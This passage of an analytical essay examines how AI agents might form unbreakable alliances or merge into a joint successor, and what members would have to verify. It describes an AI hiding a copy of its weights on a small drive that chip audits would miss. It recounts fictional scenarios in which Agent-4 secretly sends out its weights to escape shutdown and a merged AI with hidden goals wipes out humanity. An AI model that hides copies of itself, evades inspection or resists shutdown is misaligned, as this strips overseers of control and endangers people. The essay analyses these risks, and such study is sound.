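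The parties then compete before anyone has committed. Suppose that chance decides which party makes the first binding offer, and that if the party that receives it refuses, chance decides again. At the start, each party can expect 33 units on average. If A goes first, it can offer B slightly more than 33, and B will accept because it can expect only 33 if it refuses. A keeps almost 67 and C gets nothing. David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 model of legislatures uses this kind of bargaining. If speed rather than chance decides who goes first, the parties have a reason to commit in haste, as in the commitment races that Kokotajlo described.

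They could avoid this with a different commitment. A and B could each promise, on condition that the other does the same, to accept only an equal division among all three. No pair could then form. Each party would exchange an equal chance of getting 67, 33 or nothing for a certain 33. A cautious party would prefer the certainty, as would one that expected the contest to destroy some of the units, but a party confident of being first would prefer the contest.

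Binding can also remove a protection that outsiders had without it. In the example from Acemoglu and colleagues, C was safe because A feared what B would do after they eliminated C. If A and B can bind themselves permanently, A no longer has that fear, and attacking C becomes worthwhile for both. If all three divide 100 units in proportion to power, A, B and C get 25, 33 and 42. If A and B eliminate C, they get 43 and 57.

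### What the allies would have to check

Before relying on such an alliance, each member would need to verify several things about the others, some of them again and again.

An agent that can copy itself has no obvious identity over time. If an alliance divides its income equally among its members, an agent that makes nine copies of itself can claim ten shares. The terms therefore have to treat an agent and all its copies and successors as one member. Bostrom considers a similar problem for a singleton that sends colonists across the galaxy. Each colonist would have a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, one of which would require it to give all its descendants the same desire. The checks on new descendants would become stricter as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero.

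How quickly it approaches zero is important. If each generation has a 0.1% chance of defecting, the chance that a single line of descendants stays loyal for 1,000 generations is

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37.

If the checks improve enough to halve the risk of defection in every generation, the total risk over all time stays below 0.2%. But if the number of agents also doubles in every generation, twice as many agents are each half as likely to defect, and the risk in each generation stays the same. The chance that they all stay loyal for 1,000 generations is then back to about 37%, so the checks have to improve faster than the population grows.

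Members of a permanent alliance need to know whether an ally's goals will change. Searches for hidden goals in today's language models are unreliable, and even a perfect search would reveal only what an agent wants now. In one version of Bostrom's safety pacts, an agent appoints a copy of its earlier self to reverse unwelcome changes. This protects the agent's own values but may not protect its allies, because the copy might approve a change that made the agent more likely to betray them. If the allies had their own veto, they would have a great deal of power over the agent's mind. They could instead forbid all change, but Bostrom considers a society without growth or experiment undesirable in itself.

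An agent can pass every inspection and still have a hidden copy of itself or a hidden store of weapons. Governments would face part of this problem under Plan A, a 2026 proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China on building superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, new and existing AI chips would go to data centres that both sides could audit. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories can make them, so auditors could track new chips from the factory. Finding existing chips would be slightly harder. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the equipment for checking them would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new one.

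A secret project with 1% of the world's computing power probably could not keep up in a race to build better AI. But an agent that only wants to preserve an unbound copy of itself needs much less. The weights of Llama 4 Maverick take up about 400 GB, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A stored copy would need no computing power until it was run, so counting chips would not reveal it.

While allies have a common enemy, a member that attacks its partners also weakens its own defence. Victory removes that restraint, along with any outside power that might have punished the traitor. The alliance could divide control of weapons or energy so that no member can use them alone, but it would have to maintain this division as some members became richer or more capable than others. Controlling members' motivations would avoid this problem if it worked, because a member that did not want to betray the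 others would not need policing.

### Building a joint successor

Most of these checks are necessary because the allies remain separate agents, but they could merge instead. In *trade or merge?*, a post to a mailing list on advanced AI, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without knowing everything about each other. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the companies then have to make sure that the managers and staff of a larger company act in its interests.

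Two AIs might escape both problems by building a third AI and handing over everything they own to it. Suppose each has a *utility function*, a formula that assigns every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. The successor would try to maximise a weighted average of the two:

*U* = *wU*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *w*)*U*<sub>2</sub>.

The parents would have to inspect the successor only once, while building it. Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. Societies of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily until only one was left. Minds that cannot merge could change themselves to pursue a common goal, if a trusted third party checked that they had all done it. But this process might stop when two groups remained, because no third party would be left to check them.

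Two months later, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) showed that agents might have good reason to refuse this kind of merger. In one example, an AI wants to turn at least 60% of the accessible universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn at least 60% into staples. Anything less is worthless to them. They cannot both succeed, and a destructive war could leave both with less than 60%.

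Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI could merge into a joint successor that would have a 90% chance of success if it made paperclips and 89% if it made staples. If the successor weighted both goals equally, paperclips would score 0.45 and staples 0.445, so it would always make paperclips. The staple AI would get nothing, so it would refuse to merge. Both AIs would accept a successor that chose by tossing a coin, because each would then have about a 45% chance of getting what it wants. But a successor that maximises the average has no reason to make staples when the coin lands that way. The only joint successor both AIs would accept is therefore irrational by the standards of decision theory. Alternatively, they could toss the coin first and build only the winner's AI. The loser would then want to back out, so they would need a binding contract before the toss.

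Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which could otherwise buy something worth 2 units, and the safe's contents are worth 3. Each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its own combination, so each would try it. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. It would expect only 1.35 units from a try and leave the safe alone, so the two AIs would refuse to merge.

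When the parents' beliefs conflict, their successor might be wiser than they are, since at most one of them can be right. But the parents have to agree before it can exist. Andrew Critch later showed that agents with different beliefs would both prefer a successor that gradually gave more weight to whichever of them made better predictions, because each would expect its own predictions to be better.

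A more basic objection is that AIs may not have utility functions that anyone can extract and combine. The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* makes this point and compares two AIs reading each other's code to two people studying each other's brain scans. Developers could instead train a successor to follow an agreed description of its goals, much as AI companies already train models to follow written principles. They would then need to check whether the training had worked, which again requires a difficult search for hidden goals. A merger still has the advantage that both sides can watch the successor's training from the beginning, so neither has to rely on the other's account of it.

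Merging does not stop an AI from hiding copies of itself outside the merger. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario, two AIs do something like a "corporate merger" so that neither can betray the other. Deep-1, which already runs most of a Chinese AI company, and Agent-4, which let the company steal it from an American rival, form a joint entity with hundreds of thousands of copies of both. When the company later decides to shut down the copies of Agent-4, Agent-4 secretly sends its weights to computers around the world. Agent-4 is still Deep-1's ally in the story, but a less friendly partner could have done the same to escape the merger.

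### People outside the alliance

A joint successor could harm anyone who was not a party to the compromise, as it does in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. The United States and China are close to war in 2029 and accept a peace agreement negotiated by their AIs, which both secretly have goals that their developers did not intend. The treaty produces a new AI, Consensus-1, which serves a compromise between those goals instead of the interests of either country. The robot economy keeps growing until it needs the land where people live, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

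This is a story whose stated aim is predictive accuracy, and it does not show that such an outcome is likely. But the outcome does not depend on any failure of verification between the two AIs, which could have checked Consensus-1 perfectly and found exactly what they had agreed on. The people who celebrated the treaty, however, could not tell what it would do.

Robin Hanson is more hopeful. He compares people in a world of far more capable robots to pensioners choosing a country to retire to. Pensioners have few useful skills to offer, so they mainly need the residents to respect their property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws they use with people, people could live comfortably on a small share of an enormous economy. Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace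 among themselves, and so would have no reason to preserve laws that also protected people.

Dai also warns that an AI that lets people shut it down or change its goals may be unable to merge with one that doesn't allow this, because the people could later change the successor too. If merging brings a large advantage, controllable AIs could lose out to uncontrollable ones.

People could try to become parties to the compromise while they still have something to bargain with. They would have to be careful about the terms. Suppose a successor gives people's interests a weight of 1% and another party's interests a weight of 99%. If each side's benefit rises in proportion to its resources, the successor gets the highest score by giving everything to the other party. People get 1% only if extra resources become less valuable as a party gets more of them. For example, if benefits rise with the logarithm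 of resources, the successor chooses people's share *x* to maximise

0.01 ln *x* + 0.99 ln(1 − *x*),

and the answer is exactly 1%. People would do better to negotiate a guaranteed share than a weight in a formula.

Little would stop the other party from demanding less generous terms or building the successor without people. A human role in the agreement may not be enough either. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which Consensus-1 enforces a treaty designed by people, objects that people would no longer have any real power once Consensus-1 was in charge.

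### A mistake that nobody could undo

An alliance that nobody can leave can also harm its members, because it preserves a bad arrangement as reliably as a good one. In the three-party example, B might accept 33 units because A made the first offer, and then remain the junior partner forever. The members might later discover that they had misunderstood their own interests, or that new kinds of agent deserved a share. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton would reduce some risks but could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

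An expiry date would limit the damage, but it would bring back the danger the alliance was meant to remove. Each member would have a reason to attack shortly before the end, and the others to act before that. A right to change the terms by majority vote has a similar weakness, because a majority could use it to take everything from the minority.

Bostrom replies that a singleton could be quite minimal. It could let its inhabitants live in different ways and try new things, as long as it could still step in if something threatened its constitution. Agents could go further and make only a few prohibitions permanent, such as a ban on attacking one another or taking what another member owns. They could then leave a joint project, renegotiate their shares or change their goals without putting anyone's survival at risk. A narrow commitment like this would probably also be easier to verify, since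 partners would have to check only that an agent could not attack them, not that it would share their aims forever.

A ban on violence alone would not stop slower-growing members from gradually declining. If Bostrom is right that unrestricted competition could eliminate most of what people value, this could still happen peacefully. To prevent it, the alliance would also need taxes or limits on copying, and a way to correct these measures if they turned out to be wrong.

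Who takes part at the start may therefore matter as much as how firmly they bind themselves. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues for spreading power widely while keeping the ability to coordinate. Suppose each person values a unit of money at 1 if they spend it on their own projects, and at 0.2 if anyone spends it on a cause they all care about. Three people would gain only 0.6 in total from a unit spent on the cause, so they would rather keep their money. Ten people would gain 2, so they would all benefit from a tax that made everyone contribute. The paper also warns against dividing power so completely that people could not agree on such a tax.

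A broad alliance also leaves fewer outsiders to exploit and makes it less likely that one member's mistake becomes a permanent rule for everyone. But it is harder to negotiate than a two-party deal, and A and B can always gain by making their own agreement first.

### The terms of membership

An honest member gives up its freedom to change its mind and any better offer it might later receive. It may also have to let rivals examine its thoughts and supervise its upgrades. If the members merge, it stops existing as a separate agent.

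To cheat, an agent would have to deceive its partners about its goals or hide something from them. Hiding a copy of itself might take only a small drive and a safe place to keep it. Penalties would be a weak deterrent, because an agent that betrayed its last rivals would have nobody left to punish it. The alliance therefore has to make betrayal impossible or almost certain to fail, whereas an employer or a regulator could just make cheating unprofitable.

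Checking would continue for as long as the alliance lasted, because any upgrade or new copy could introduce a change. Merging the members into a single successor would replace most of this work with one very thorough inspection of the successor and a search for anything the original members had held back.

As long as there are many independent agents, allies can choose an inspector with no stake in the result and replace one that lies. Each merger or victory leaves fewer potential inspectors. The last two coalitions would have to inspect each other or rely on proofs that both could check without trusting anyone.
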